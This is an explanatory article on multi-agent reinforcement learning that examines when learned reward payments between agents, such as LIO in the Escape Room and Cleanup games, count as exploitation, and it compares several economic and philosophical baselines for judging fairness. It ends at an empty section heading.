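# When Is Paid Cooperation Between Learning Agents Exploitative, and When Should an Agent Refuse the Payment?

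## How do learning agents pay one another, and why might that be unfair?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies several such agents learning in the same environment. In some of these systems, agents can send reward to one another, so an agent that benefits from another's work can pay for it. These payments often enable cooperation in groups that would otherwise fail to cooperate, but they can also let one agent get demanding work out of another for very little. Philosophers and economists were debating when such bargains are exploitative long before learning agents existed, and most of the difficulties they encountered also arise for learning agents.

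### Rewards, policies and social dilemmas

At each step of a task, the agent observes part of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick, which assigns a probability to each available action for every observation. Its return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, which is one full run of the task. Later rewards usually count slightly less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 10 that arrives after three steps adds 10 × 0.99³, or about 9.7, to the return.

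An agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase its expected return. In the policy-gradient methods relevant here, the agent plays an episode, then makes each action it took more or less probable depending on the return that followed. It learns only from actions it tries, so it must keep trying some that look worse.

A Markov game extends this to several agents that share one environment, though each may see only part of it. Their actions together determine what happens next and what reward each agent gets. To each agent, the others are part of the environment, and they are difficult to deal with because their behaviour keeps changing as they learn.

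Agents that each pursue their own return can land in a social dilemma, where each gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all do so. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one common version, two players each lose 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and its partner loses 3. Defecting saves a player 1 whatever the other does, so two selfish learners end up losing 2 each when they could have lost 1 each by cooperating.

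*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses a definition of a social dilemma that extends to Markov games, where cooperation is a policy rather than a single move. Agents must do better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and better than a lone cooperator does among defectors. They must also have a reason to defect, which can be greed or fear. Greed applies if an agent does better by taking advantage of cooperators than by joining them, and fear applies if it does better by defecting with the others than by cooperating alone.

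### Learning to pay

One way to resolve a social dilemma is to change the rewards. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) use an outside planning agent that gives the players bonuses and penalties. The planner aims to maximize the players' total reward, and it learns which bonuses and penalties work by predicting how the players will update their policies.

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents pay one another by adding a "gift" to the actions each agent can choose. They believed theirs was the first study of rewards between peers in this field, but Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *History Matters*, point to a 2018 scheme in which selfish agents traded actions for reward.

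Agents have difficulty learning to use a gift action because ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with what follows in the same episode. A payment shows its effect only after the recipient has updated its policy, often many episodes later. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced LIO, a method designed around this delay. The learned payments at issue in the exploitation debate originated with LIO.

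A LIO agent has two parts that train separately: a policy, and an incentive function. The incentive function takes the agent's own observation and the actions the others have just chosen, and produces a payment to each of them, somewhere between zero and a ceiling that the experimenters set. It cannot impose fines. Training repeats this cycle:

1. All agents play an episode with their current policies and incentive functions.
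2. Each recipient adds the payments it received to its environmental reward and updates its policy on the total, as if all of it had come from the environment.
3. The agents play a new episode with the updated policies.
4. Each giver takes its own environmental return from the new episode, subtracts a charge for what it paid out in the earlier one, and adjusts its incentive function to raise the result.

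The adjustment in step 4 uses the chain rule of calculus. For each recipient, the giver calculates how much a slightly larger payment would have changed that recipient's policy, multiplies this by how much such a change affects the giver's own environmental return, and then sums the products over all recipients. To do this, the giver needs to know how the others learn. In the basic version of LIO, it has direct access to their parameters. In a decentralised version, it estimates them from observed behaviour, which also worked, but more slowly.

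In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a recipient becomes more likely to cooperate when the payment for cooperating exceeds the payment for defecting by more than 1, because defecting is otherwise better for it by 1. The recipient's cooperation is worth 2 to the giver whatever the giver does, so each update raises the payment for cooperating and lowers the payment for defecting. Yang and colleagues used this to prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation, assuming that giving is free.

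In the other games, agents are penalized for giving reward, and the weight of the penalty has to be set carefully. If it is too high, payments shrink to zero before any agent has learned what they achieve. Without a penalty, agents may give away reward for no purpose. The penalty applies only to the incentive function, not to the reward that the giver's policy learns from.

In step 4, a LIO giver maximises its own reward without regard to how the recipient fares. The recipient's policy matters only through its effect on the giver's reward, whereas the planner of Baumann and colleagues maximises everyone's combined reward. If small payments change the recipient's behaviour as much as large ones do, the charge for giving leads the giver to favour small ones.

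### The Escape Room

Yang and colleagues devised a small game to test the method. In its two-player form, both agents start between a lever and a door, and the door opens only if one of them pulls the lever. The other agent can then leave through the door, which brings a reward of *d* (10 in the original game) and ends the episode. Pulling the lever or walking to a closed door carries a penalty of 1, and staying put carries none. If nobody gets out, the episode ends after five steps.

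Suppose the agent at the door pays the agent at the lever an amount *x*, and bears the full cost of doing so. With payments included, and if they coordinate at once, the lever agent ends with *x* − 1 and the door agent with *d* − *x*. For *d* = 10 this gives:

| Payment *x* | Lever agent, *x* − 1 | Door agent, 10 − *x* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 10 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
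| 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 9 |

Any payment above 1 makes pulling the lever better than staying put, and any payment below 10 leaves the door agent with a gain. Both agents therefore benefit from any payment between 1 and 10, and their combined gain is the same whatever the amount.

Over 20 runs, Yang and colleagues found that independent learners without payments either stayed where they were or both headed for the door, and their combined return was negative. Agents with a plain "give reward" action solved the game in some runs and failed in others. LIO agents came close to the maximum of 9. They also came close to the maximum of 8 in a three-player version that needs two agents at the lever.

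These are impressive results for cooperation, but they are combined rewards, and a total of 9 is compatible with every row of the table. The experiment ruled out an even split from the start. Yang and colleagues capped each payment at 2, which is enough to outweigh the penalty for pulling the lever. In an episode that ends in one step, the lever agent could therefore finish with at most 1 and the door agent with at least 8.

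A giver can also stop paying. *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, describes how a giver can induce a policy that at first benefits both sides, then stop paying once the recipient's behaviour has settled. An agent that pulls the lever in nearly every episode rarely samples the alternative, so it is slow to learn that staying put has become the better choice. Continued cooperation without payment need not be exploitative, since Baumann and colleagues found games in which cooperation stayed stable after they switched the planner off. But in the Escape Room, the lever agent loses 1 each time it pulls the lever at *x* = 0, so it has no such reason to continue.

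In the original experiments, the lever agent was still receiving some payment at the end of training. Yang and colleagues link this to exploration. Both agents had to make at least a tenth of their moves at random, and the giver has a continuing reason to pay a recipient that may stray at any moment. If this is right, the lever agent is still paid only because it is unreliable, which gives it little protection.

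### Cleanup

Hughes and colleagues introduced Cleanup, a richer game with the same tension. Agents collect apples from a field for a reward of 1 each, while a body of water slowly fills with waste. The more waste there is, the fewer new apples grow, and above a certain level none grow. Every episode begins just past that level, so some agent has to clean the water and leave the apples to the others.

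Yang and colleagues used small maps with two agents and sharpened the dilemma by changing the controls so that an agent could clean only by going to the river, away from the apples. Two LIO agents divided the work, with one cleaning while the other collected almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. Together they gathered far more than ordinary learners, which learned to clean but then competed for the apples. Their result approached that of a centralised system trained on the joint reward.

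When Yang and colleagues paired the harvester with scripted partners, they found that for much of training it paid considerably more for shots of the cleaning beam that removed waste than for shots that missed. Later it began paying for misses too, probably because its real partner no longer missed and the harvester had gradually stopped distinguishing misses from hits.

The split leaves the cleaner vulnerable because it collects almost no apples of its own and depends on the harvester for nearly its whole return. The lever agent in the Escape Room, by contrast, can at least stay put and lose nothing. As in that game, the apple count measures how well the pair does but not how the two share the proceeds.

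### Refusal, misuse and the word "exploitation"

In LIO, Yang and colleagues assume that a recipient cannot reject an incentive. The incentive goes straight into the total reward from which the recipient learns, so the recipient has no chance to weigh the offer and decline it. They suggested that a more intelligent agent might accept only some incentives, based on its judgement of the other agents' behaviour. They also conceded that, with every agent still maximising its own reward, it remains open "how to prevent an agent from misusing the incentive function to exploit others".

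These arrangements can be lopsided. In one of their experiments, a LIO agent paired with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma defected and paid its partner to cooperate. Before payments, the partner loses 3 and the LIO agent loses nothing. The partner does better than under mutual defection only if it is paid more than 1, and it cannot hold the LIO agent to that payment. Chelărescu (2021) warns in *Deception in Social Learning*, a review of these methods, that by letting others alter its reward, an agent trusts their judgement, and they may steer it into policies against its interest.

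Researchers are still developing peer payment in 2026. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) find that agents using LIO cooperate less well when the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma are rescaled, and they compare LIO with a newer scheme. Lu and colleagues have agents pay for help in a separate virtual currency, with the aim of supporting delegation among language-model agents.

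"Exploit" here means to take unfair advantage of someone, which differs from two technical uses of the word. In the exploration–exploitation trade-off, to exploit is to choose the action that looks best on present knowledge instead of trying another, which need not involve anyone else. In game theory, exploitability measures how far a set of strategies is from equilibrium. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) defines it as the most that any one player could gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. It is zero exactly when no player can gain this way, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

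A deal can have zero exploitability in the game-theoretic sense, meaning that neither agent could do better by changing only its own move, and still look unfair. Suppose that in a single step of the Escape Room with *d* = 10, the door agent makes a binding promise to pay the lever agent 1.1 for pulling the lever. The lever agent ends with 0.1 and would get 0 by staying put or −1 by walking to the door. The door agent ends with 8.9 and has no better move either. Chelărescu's thesis proposes a measure of exploitation in the moral sense, which counts an agent as exploited when it earns less, payments included, than it would have earned by learning alone.

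## Is an agent exploited if it earns less than it would have earned alone?

The return test in Chelărescu's thesis compares an agent's results in two training runs. In one, all the agents are independent learners, which learn from the environment's rewards alone. In the other, they can also pay one another and learn from the payments. An agent that earns less in the run with payments counts as exploited, and the shortfall measures by how much. For agent *i* in episode *t*, the formula is

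*e*ᵢ(*t*) = max(0, *A*ᵢ(*t*) − *S*ᵢ(*t*)),

where *A* is the agent's return as an independent learner and *S* is its return in the run with incentives. *S* includes payments: those the agent receives add to it, and those it sends reduce it. The independent learners use an actor-critic method, a policy-gradient method with an extra component (the critic) that estimates how much return to expect, so that the agent can tell whether an action turned out better or worse than usual.

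The score is the maximum of 0 and the agent's loss relative to acting alone, so gains don't affect it. An agent that would have earned 5 alone scores 2 if it earns 3 with incentives, and 0 if it earns 5 or 100.

Chelărescu also defines a fair incentive as a payment at least equal to the recipient's opportunity cost, which is what the recipient gives up by cooperating instead of following a policy that rejects all incentives. For an agent that receives payments but makes none, this definition agrees with the formula. If the agent earns *w* from the environment while cooperating and receives *p* in payments, its return is *w* + *p*. That is less than *A* exactly when *p* is less than the opportunity cost, *A* − *w*. In the Escape Room, the lever agent's opportunity cost is 1, so any payment below 1 is unfair.

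Chelărescu also concludes from the test that an agent that earned less than it would have alone should have stopped following the incentives, much as workers strike when their pay stops. This is hard to dispute for a self-interested agent, because its only reason to cooperate was to raise its return, and cooperating lowered it. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the two sides ought to divide their gains.

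### How a paid agent ends up below the line

A recipient that adjusted instantly would stop pulling the lever as soon as the payment fell below 1. The recipient loses because it adjusts slowly and keeps pulling the lever after the giver stops paying.

Once the recipient pulls the lever in nearly every episode, the giver cuts its payments because they still cost it something but barely change the recipient's behavior. Yang and colleagues noticed in one of their Escape Room runs that the agent at the door did not always need to pay. They suggested that payment could become unnecessary under LIO once the recipient was sufficiently inclined to cooperate.

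A simplified case shows how slowly the recipient can respond. Suppose it loses 1 if it pulls the lever and nothing if it stays put. If it pulls with probability *p* and gets no payment, its expected return is −*p*. With the standard way of turning a network's outputs into probabilities, the learning signal against pulling is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This product is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99, so the signal is about 25 times weaker for a recipient that almost always pulls. Chelărescu describes such an agent as stuck. In this simplified case, it would eventually stop pulling, but only after losing almost 1 per episode for a long time.

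Yang and colleagues had already recorded a loss of this kind in an appendix to the LIO paper. They fixed the roles in a two-player Escape Room, so that one agent could leave through the door for 10 and the other could only pull the lever or stay put. When both were ordinary learners, the second agent learned to stay put and earned 0. When the first was a LIO agent, the second pulled the lever and averaged between −1 and 0, including payments. They explained that the second agent had learned to cooperate early and then explored less and less, so it might not go back to staying put even when the payments no longer covered its penalty. They mention this only to explain a learning curve, but it is exploitation under the return test. It is also good evidence for Chelărescu's account because it comes from separate experiments that were not designed to detect exploitation.

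Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, studied the withdrawal of payment mathematically. In their model, a payer hires the same agent over many rounds and pays it a share of the value of each success. In their example, a success is worth 1 to the payer, and the agent has three options:

| Agent's choice | Cost to the agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
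| No effort | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate effort | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Full effort | 1/2 | 1 |

A payer that has to fix one share for all rounds can earn at most 1/3 per round. It can do better against a "mean-based" learner, which favours whichever action would have earned the most in total so far. The payer offers a share slightly above 2/3 for the first half of the rounds and nothing for the second half. During the first half, the agent makes a full effort and nets about 1/6 per round. When the payments stop, moderate effort still has a high total, so the agent switches to it and loses 1/6 per round. That total falls to zero just as the last round ends. The payer averages 5/12 per round, a quarter more than with a fixed share, and the agent finishes with about 0.

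Guruganesh and colleagues proved that a payer offering a share of the outcome does best against any mean-based learner by paying for a while and then stopping. This suggests that withdrawal is not specific to LIO, but their payer plans the whole sequence of payments and knows when the interaction will end, while a LIO giver looks only one update ahead. The payer has less of an advantage if it is unsure how many rounds there will be.

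It disappears against a "no-swap-regret" learner, which, in hindsight, could not have gained much by replacing one of its actions with another throughout. The agent in the example fails this standard because it makes a moderate effort only after the payments stop, and it would have gained 1/6 in each of those rounds by making no effort.

The result of the return test also depends on the period it covers. In the example, the agent would make no effort and earn 0 without payments. With payments, it breaks even over all the rounds, so the test shows no exploitation overall, but applied to each round separately it shows exploitation throughout the second half. Chelărescu's formula works episode by episode, so it counts late losses as exploitation even if earlier earnings cover them. That seems too strict in some cases, because Guruganesh and colleagues also found many problems in which both sides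 do better when the payer pays and then stops than under the best fixed contract.

### Escape Room with a smaller reward

To test LIO for exploitation, Chelărescu needed a game in which independent learners reach a sensible result. With the original reward of 10 for leaving through the door, two independent learners both rushed to the door, which makes a comparison with them misleading. Chelărescu therefore cut the reward to 1.1. If the other agent pulls the lever with probability *q*, going to the door then has an expected return of 1.1*q* − (1 − *q*), which is positive only when *q* is above about 0.48. An agent that picks at random among the lever, the door and staying put pulls the lever only a third of the time, so early experience teaches both agents to avoid the door. In the thesis, two independent learners settled on staying put, with a return of 0 each.

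Chelărescu then ran two LIO agents in the modified game. One learned to collect the reward at the door, and the other kept pulling the lever after the payments stopped. If they coordinate at once, the door agent gets 1.1 and the lever agent gets −1. The lever agent would have earned 0 alone, so its exploitation is 1.

The game leaves very little room for a payment that passes the test:

| Payment | Lever agent | Door agent | Exploited, by how much |
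|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1.1 | Lever agent, 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.6 | Lever agent, 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | Neither |
| 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Neither |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 | Neither |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 | Door agent, 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.9 | Door agent, 0.9 |

Both agents earn at least 0 only if the payment is between 1 and 1.1. LIO can choose any payment up to 2, so this is a twentieth of its range. A perfectly coordinated episode earns the pair only 0.1, and a single wasted move loses 1, as much as ten such episodes gain. Even a well-meaning giver would find it difficult to stay within these limits, so failing here is weak evidence of how LIO would do where there is more to share.

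However, the narrow range does not explain the failure Chelărescu observed. The giver stopped paying altogether, rather than narrowly missing the right payment, and the lever agent kept pulling the lever. The same could happen with a large surplus. In the fixed-role game of Yang and colleagues, the LIO agent received 10 at the door, and its partner still ended below 0.

Poor tuning may have contributed. Chelărescu kept the default LIO settings, which Yang and colleagues had tuned for a door reward of 10. Altmann and colleagues found that LIO's learned payments depend on the scale of the environment's rewards, so a giver with these settings may perform poorly with a reward of 1.1.

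### Cleanup, where the payer loses

In Cleanup, the agent that paid earned less than it would have earned alone. Chelărescu trained two LIO agents, and, as in the original experiments, one cleaned and the other harvested. Including payments, the cleaner's return reached about +100 and the harvester's fell to about −60. Two independent learners earned about +5 each, so the harvester's exploitation is about 65 and the cleaner's is 0.

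Payments between the agents cancel out when their returns are added, so the pair must have collected about 40 apples per episode, four times as many as the independent learners. If the harvester picked nearly all of them, it earned about 40 from apples and paid out about 100. Any total payment between 5 and 35 would then have left both agents at least as well off as they were alone.

Chelărescu's explanation is that the cleaner stopped cooperating whenever the harvester tried to pay less. The default settings in Yang and colleagues' version of Cleanup suggest another explanation, that the harvester had little reason to pay less. An episode lasts 50 steps and an agent can pay at most 2 per step, or 100 in total. If Chelărescu kept these values, the harvester was paying close to the maximum at almost every step. The default weight on the charge for giving is 0.0001, so a payment of 100 counts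 as a loss of only 0.01 when the incentive function learns, whereas the return test deducts the full 100.

"Exploitation" is a strange word for the harvester's loss in Cleanup. The harvester's own incentive function set the payments, and the cleaner gained only by responding to the rewards it received, without tricking or pressuring the harvester into overpaying. In the Escape Room, the door agent's learning caused the lever agent's loss, and the door agent gained what the lever agent lost. The formula does not distinguish between these cases because it measures a shortfall against the baseline, whoever caused it.

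The Cleanup result may also be temporary. Chelărescu's learning curve covers 100,000 timesteps, which, taken literally, is 2,000 episodes of 50 steps. In Yang and colleagues' runs, the harvester's payments were still changing after 40,000 episodes. In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023) reran LIO in Cleanup and also found that two agents divided the work, although three agents reached no clear strategy. They reported joint rewards, so their results do not show whether their harvester also overpaid.

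The experimental evidence behind the test is thin. The thesis covers two small games with two agents each, and Chelărescu does not say how many runs are behind the results. Students at the University of Edinburgh complete such projects in around three months, according to the university's *Master's Dissertations in Reinforcement Learning*. Other work also supports the claim that givers withdraw payment. Yang and colleagues saw a paid agent lose in similar circumstances, and Guruganesh and colleagues proved a related result. The thesis is the only evidence for the harvester's loss of 60.

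### What the test protects

A major advantage of the return test is that researchers need only the returns from two sets of training runs and do not have to work out what any agent intended. Chelărescu's earlier review gives an example from Harvest, a game in which apples regrow faster when more are left nearby. An agent could pay the others to explore less and keep most of the apples for itself. It would be difficult to establish whether this agent is deceiving the others, but easy to check whether they end up with less than they would have collected without its payments.

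The agents themselves are less able to apply this test. During training, a recipient experiences only what happens when it accepts payments, so it does not know what it would have earned alone. It would have to estimate this, perhaps from a period of independent learning before the payments began. This makes it harder to tell during training than afterwards whether the recipient should stop accepting payments.

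The test also protects each agent's outside option, which is what it can get without the deal. In contract theory, economists call this protection individual rationality. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), for example, an agent accepts a contract only if it expects a utility of at least 0. Unlike a recipient in LIO, it can also end the arrangement at any step, after which it receives no payment and bears no further cost.

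Individual rationality concerns what the agent expects when it accepts a contract, while the return test concerns what it actually earns. An agent with mistaken beliefs can therefore accept a contract that looks profitable and then lose from it. Similarly, the lever agent in the modified Escape Room learned to pull the lever while doing so was profitable, then lost out when the terms changed.

Binding agreements would prevent that kind of loss. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent can propose a contract that transfers reward depending on what happens in the game. If any agent vetoes the contract, they all play the original game. If everyone accepts, the transfers are automatic, so the proposer cannot withhold payment once the others have done their part. An agent that judges its prospects correctly will not accept less than it would get without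 the contract, so it passes the return test.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that, with a wide enough choice of contracts, selfish agents in equilibrium achieve the highest possible total return. They also showed that the proposer offers the others just enough to make them accept, which leaves them with the return they would have had without a contract, and keeps the rest. If the door agent makes the proposal in the modified Escape Room, it pays the lever agent 1 for pulling the lever. The lever agent ends with 0, the same as if it had stayed put, and the door agent keeps the surplus of 0.1. By the return test, this outcome is not exploitative, although Christoffersen and colleagues call such a division "clearly unfair" in some applications.

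## Worse off than what?

The return test gives an odd result in the original Escape Room, where leaving through the door is worth 10. Chelărescu's two independent learners both went for the door, found it closed and ended at −1 each. An agent that pulls the lever for no payment also ends at −1, so its shortfall is −1 − (−1) = 0 and it does not count as exploited, although its partner gets 10. If it had stayed put, it would have ended at 0, so by that standard it has lost 1.

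Chelărescu cut the door reward to 1.1 to avoid this comparison, but the difficulty remains, and the thesis concedes that some games might need a different approach. The lever agent does the same work at the same cost in both versions. Unpaid, it scores 1 when the door is worth 1.1 and 0 when the door is worth 10, even though its partner then gains about nine times as much. The thesis's definition of a fair incentive has the same flaw. If the alternative is worth −1, pulling the lever has no opportunity cost, so the definition counts a payment of zero as fair.

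While both independent learners still move at random, going to a door worth 10 earns 10 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3, or about 2.7, on average, so both learn to go there. Once they do, either could gain 1 by staying put, so they are not in a Nash equilibrium. If the game lasts a single step, the only equilibrium is for both to stay put, because pulling the lever without pay is always a loss.

A baseline of −1 therefore reflects a failure to learn, and whoever picks the learning algorithm also sets the standard of fair treatment. A better algorithm could raise that standard considerably. If two independent learners managed to take turns at the lever, they would average 4.5 each, and a paid lever agent would need a payment of 5.5 to do as well.

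### Training alone or refusing now

The formula compares the recipient with an agent that trained alone from the first episode. Chelărescu also describes the measure as showing whether an agent already influenced by others would have done better to reject their incentives before updating its policy. These two comparisons can give very different results.

Suppose the lever agent earned good pay for a long time and now pulls the lever in 99 episodes out of 100. The giver then cuts the payment to 0.1, so the agent nets −0.9 per pull. If the agent refused the payment but kept pulling, it would net −1 per pull, so the 0.1 looks like a benefit. If it refused and stayed put from then on, it would get 0, but an agent this well trained would be slow to stop pulling. The baseline therefore depends on whether "refusing now" means what the agent could do or what it would actually do. If it means what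 the agent would actually do, then the more thoroughly a giver has trained a recipient, the less it has to pay to avoid leaving the recipient worse off.

The agent's present position is the right baseline for deciding about the next episode, since the agent cannot recover its past losses, but it is a poor baseline for judging how the giver has treated the recipient, because the giver profits from a weakness that it created. The philosopher Hillel Steiner's account, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), avoids this problem. On his account, one party exploits another if it gains more, and the other gains less, than they would have without some earlier injustice. Applying this to the lever agent would require deciding whether the early payments wronged it, and generous pay is not obviously a wrong.

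### If the other agent were absent

Some philosophers compare a person's situation with one in which the other party is absent. Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, observes that someone who buys a good or service is better off than if the seller "didn't exist at all", whereas someone who pays not to be harmed gains nothing from the other person. Wysocki (2024), in *Blackmail, Unproductive Exchanges, Fraud, and the Libertarian Theory of Voluntariness*, sets out the two conditions that together make an exchange unproductive for Nozick. The first is that the buyer would be no worse off if the seller did not exist or had nothing to do with them. The second is that the deal only relieves the buyer of something that would not threaten them if nobody could sell that relief. A deal with a blackmailer who has no interest in revealing a secret except to be paid for silence meets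 both conditions.

Nozick's conditions concern the buyer. In the Escape Room, the buyer is the door agent, which gains from the lever agent's work, so the exchange is productive however little the lever agent gets. To detect the lever agent's loss, the comparison has to cover both agents. Wolff's review of Gijs van Donselaar's *The Right to Exploit* (2009) quotes a definition that does this, which the book adapts from the philosopher David Gauthier. A relation is parasitic if one party is worse off and the other better off than they would have been without each other.

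A single agent in the Escape Room can do no better than stay put and get 0, because it cannot both hold the lever and leave through the door. The unpaid lever agent gets less than 0, and its partner gets far more. By van Donselaar's definition, their relation is parasitic until the payment reaches 1, however badly two independent learners would have played. In Cleanup, though, the same definition makes the cleaner the parasite, because the harvester would have done better alone and the cleaner earned far more than it could have by itself.

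In *Who Exploits Who?*, Widerquist (2006) gives an example in which changing the baseline changes whether someone counts as a parasite. Alone on an island, Ann can grow 4 units of food and Ben can grow 6. Working together, they grow 10 and take 5 each. Ann gets 1 more than she would without Ben, and Ben gets 1 less than he would without Ann, so Ann is a parasite by this baseline. But if they split the land equally and worked separately, Ann would grow 2 and Ben 3. Compared with that, both gain from working together.

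Widerquist objects that comparing people with a world in which the other is absent confuses exploitation with scarcity. Ben would have had to share the island with any neighbour, so part of his loss has nothing to do with Ann in particular. As a remedy, Widerquist considers replacing the other party with someone else instead of removing them. Researchers could do the same with learning agents by replacing the other agent with a copy of the one being assessed. In Cleanup, the two independent learners earned about 5 each while competing for the same apples, and either might have earned more alone. An agent that earned 7 with payments would pass the return test, but it could fail a comparison with being alone just because it had to share the apples.

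A comparison that removes one party must also specify who, if anyone, takes that party's place. Nozick considered the possibility that a second blackmailer would have found the same secret and asked for more, in which case the victim is better off with the first. Wysocki replies that the right comparison is with a world where the blackmailer is gone and nobody takes his place. Experiments with three or more agents need a similar rule, because another giver may replace the one the experimenter removes and pay even less.

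Parasitism is not always wrong, either. Wolff points out that a poor widow and her children who live on a rich person's taxes are parasites under the definition, but few people would say that they exploit anyone. Widerquist's earlier *Does She Exploit or Doesn't She?* (2005) argues that in many plausible cases nobody can know whether parasitism exists. This is less of a problem with simulated agents, because a researcher can delete one and run the game again.

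### Leaving with a share of the resources

The economist John Roemer proposed a test for exploitation that supposes a group leaves society and takes some resources with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the group is exploited if it would be better off leaving, the rest of society would be worse off, and the rest dominates the group. Roemer later added that the rest of society must also be worse off than at present if it were the one to leave, with only its own possessions. He distinguishes types of exploitation by what the group takes. Exploitation is feudal if the group would gain by leaving with what it already owns, as with serfs who would do better to keep their land and stop paying the lord. It is capitalist if the group would gain only by taking an equal share of society's transferable property. A socialist version divides up skills and talents as well.

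The test is about groups, so suppose that four agents play the Escape Room in two pairs, and that an agent needs a key to go out through a door. Each door agent has a key and pays its lever agent *x*. If the two lever agents withdraw with only what they own, they have no key and can do no better than stay put for 0, so they gain by withdrawing only if *x* is below 1. If they withdraw with an equal share of the keys, they have one key between them. One can then pull a lever while the other goes out, which earns them 9 together, or 4.5 each if they split it. In that case they gain by withdrawing whenever *x* is below 5.5, and the door agents, left with one key, lose.

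Two people may therefore agree on every fact about the game but disagree about whether a payment of 3 is exploitative, because they disagree about who ought to have the keys, which can't be determined from the rewards.

The philosopher Jon Elster found a case in which Roemer's distributive conditions give the wrong answer. Two groups have equal resources and never trade. One group is puritan and works hard, but only because it can look down on the other, lazy group and believe it damned. The lazy group works little because it wrongly blames the puritans' grim lives on long hours. If the lazy group left with its share of the resources, it would be better off and the puritans would be worse off. By Roemer's distributive conditions, the puritans therefore exploit the lazy group, although they take nothing from it. Roemer also requires dominance, in order to exclude such cases. According to the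 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Will Kymlicka objected that this requirement has no connection with the unequal ownership that was supposed to explain what is wrong with exploitation, and Roemer admitted that dominance was unclear.

Learning agents are prone to the kind of influence Elster had in mind. The independent learners that ran for the door had each learned the wrong lesson from the other's stray visits to the lever, though neither had paid or bargained with the other. A comparison of returns includes such losses as well as those that payments cause.

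### What the agent was owed

Work on the definition of harm treats the choice of baseline more openly. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define the harm an action does as the expected value of

max(0, *U*(default) − *U*(actual)),

where *U* is how well off the person is, and the default is some other action that the agent might have taken. Apart from the averaging, this has the same form as Chelărescu's formula. The difference is that anyone who uses it has to name the default, and Richens and colleagues argue that no single default suits every case. Suppose a patient dies untreated. If guidelines required a doctor to treat the patient, the natural comparison is with treatment, and the doctor did harm. If a passer-by with no duty of care did nothing, the natural comparison is with doing nothing, and the passer-by did none.

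Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level instead of a better one. Their example is a customer who decides not to tip a waiter. The causes and the sums of money are the same everywhere, but the customer harms the waiter in the United States, where the waiter can count on a tip, and only fails to do him a favour in a European country where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default, and they regard it as an advantage that people who disagree about harm can trace their disagreement to that choice.

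Nozick draws a related distinction between being worse off than one would otherwise have been and being at a disadvantage compared with the normal situation. Banning someone's only way of earning a living puts them at a disadvantage, but banning the most profitable of their several options does not.

If the door agent had promised 2 and paid 1.5, the lever agent would end at 0.5, which is better than staying put but 0.5 less than it was owed. LIO agents make no promises, so an entitlement would need another basis, perhaps past practice. Beckers and colleagues suggest that a caddy who has received new golf clubs at the start of every season can reasonably expect them again. Applied to learning agents, this reasoning would oblige a giver to keep making its early payments, which seems harsh if it was still learning what those payments achieved.

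Both definitions also deal with losses that would have happened anyway, as the lever agent's would have in the original game. Richens and colleagues describe a thief, Alice, who steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before a second thief, Eve, would have. Bob would have lost the clubs either way, so a plain comparison shows no harm. Similarly, the unpaid lever agent would otherwise have lost 1 by running to the closed door. Richens and colleagues instead imagine that Alice does not rob Bob, but hold fixed the fact that Eve did not rob him either. Bob then keeps his clubs, so Alice harmed him. The same method would hold fixed the fact that the lever agent did not run to the door. Without pulling the lever, it would have stayed put, so the pull made it 1 worse off.

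That answer is intuitive, but deciding what to keep fixed also takes judgement. Richens and colleagues compare two cases. In one, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which prevents a better thief from stealing $2. In the other, someone shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. The cases have the same causal structure, yet intuitively the thief harms Bob and the shooter does not. A giver that profits by drawing an agent away from the closed door, and does so for that profit, looks more like the thief.

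In the original game, a lever agent that receives a payment of *x* ends up with *x* − 1. Under each baseline, the smallest payment that passes therefore equals the amount by which the agent falls short of that baseline when unpaid.

| Baseline | Value to the lever agent | Smallest payment that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents train alone | −1 | 0 |
| Refuse now, but keep pulling the lever | −1 | 0 |
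| Refuse now and stay put | 0 | 1 |
| The other agent is absent | 0 | 1 |
| Leave with what one owns | 0 | 1 |
| Receive a promised payment of 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Leave with an equal share of the keys | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Choosing a baseline here amounts to setting a minimum price. Some philosophers accept this and compare the actual deal with a fair one, so they must say what a fair deal would be.

### How many episodes to count

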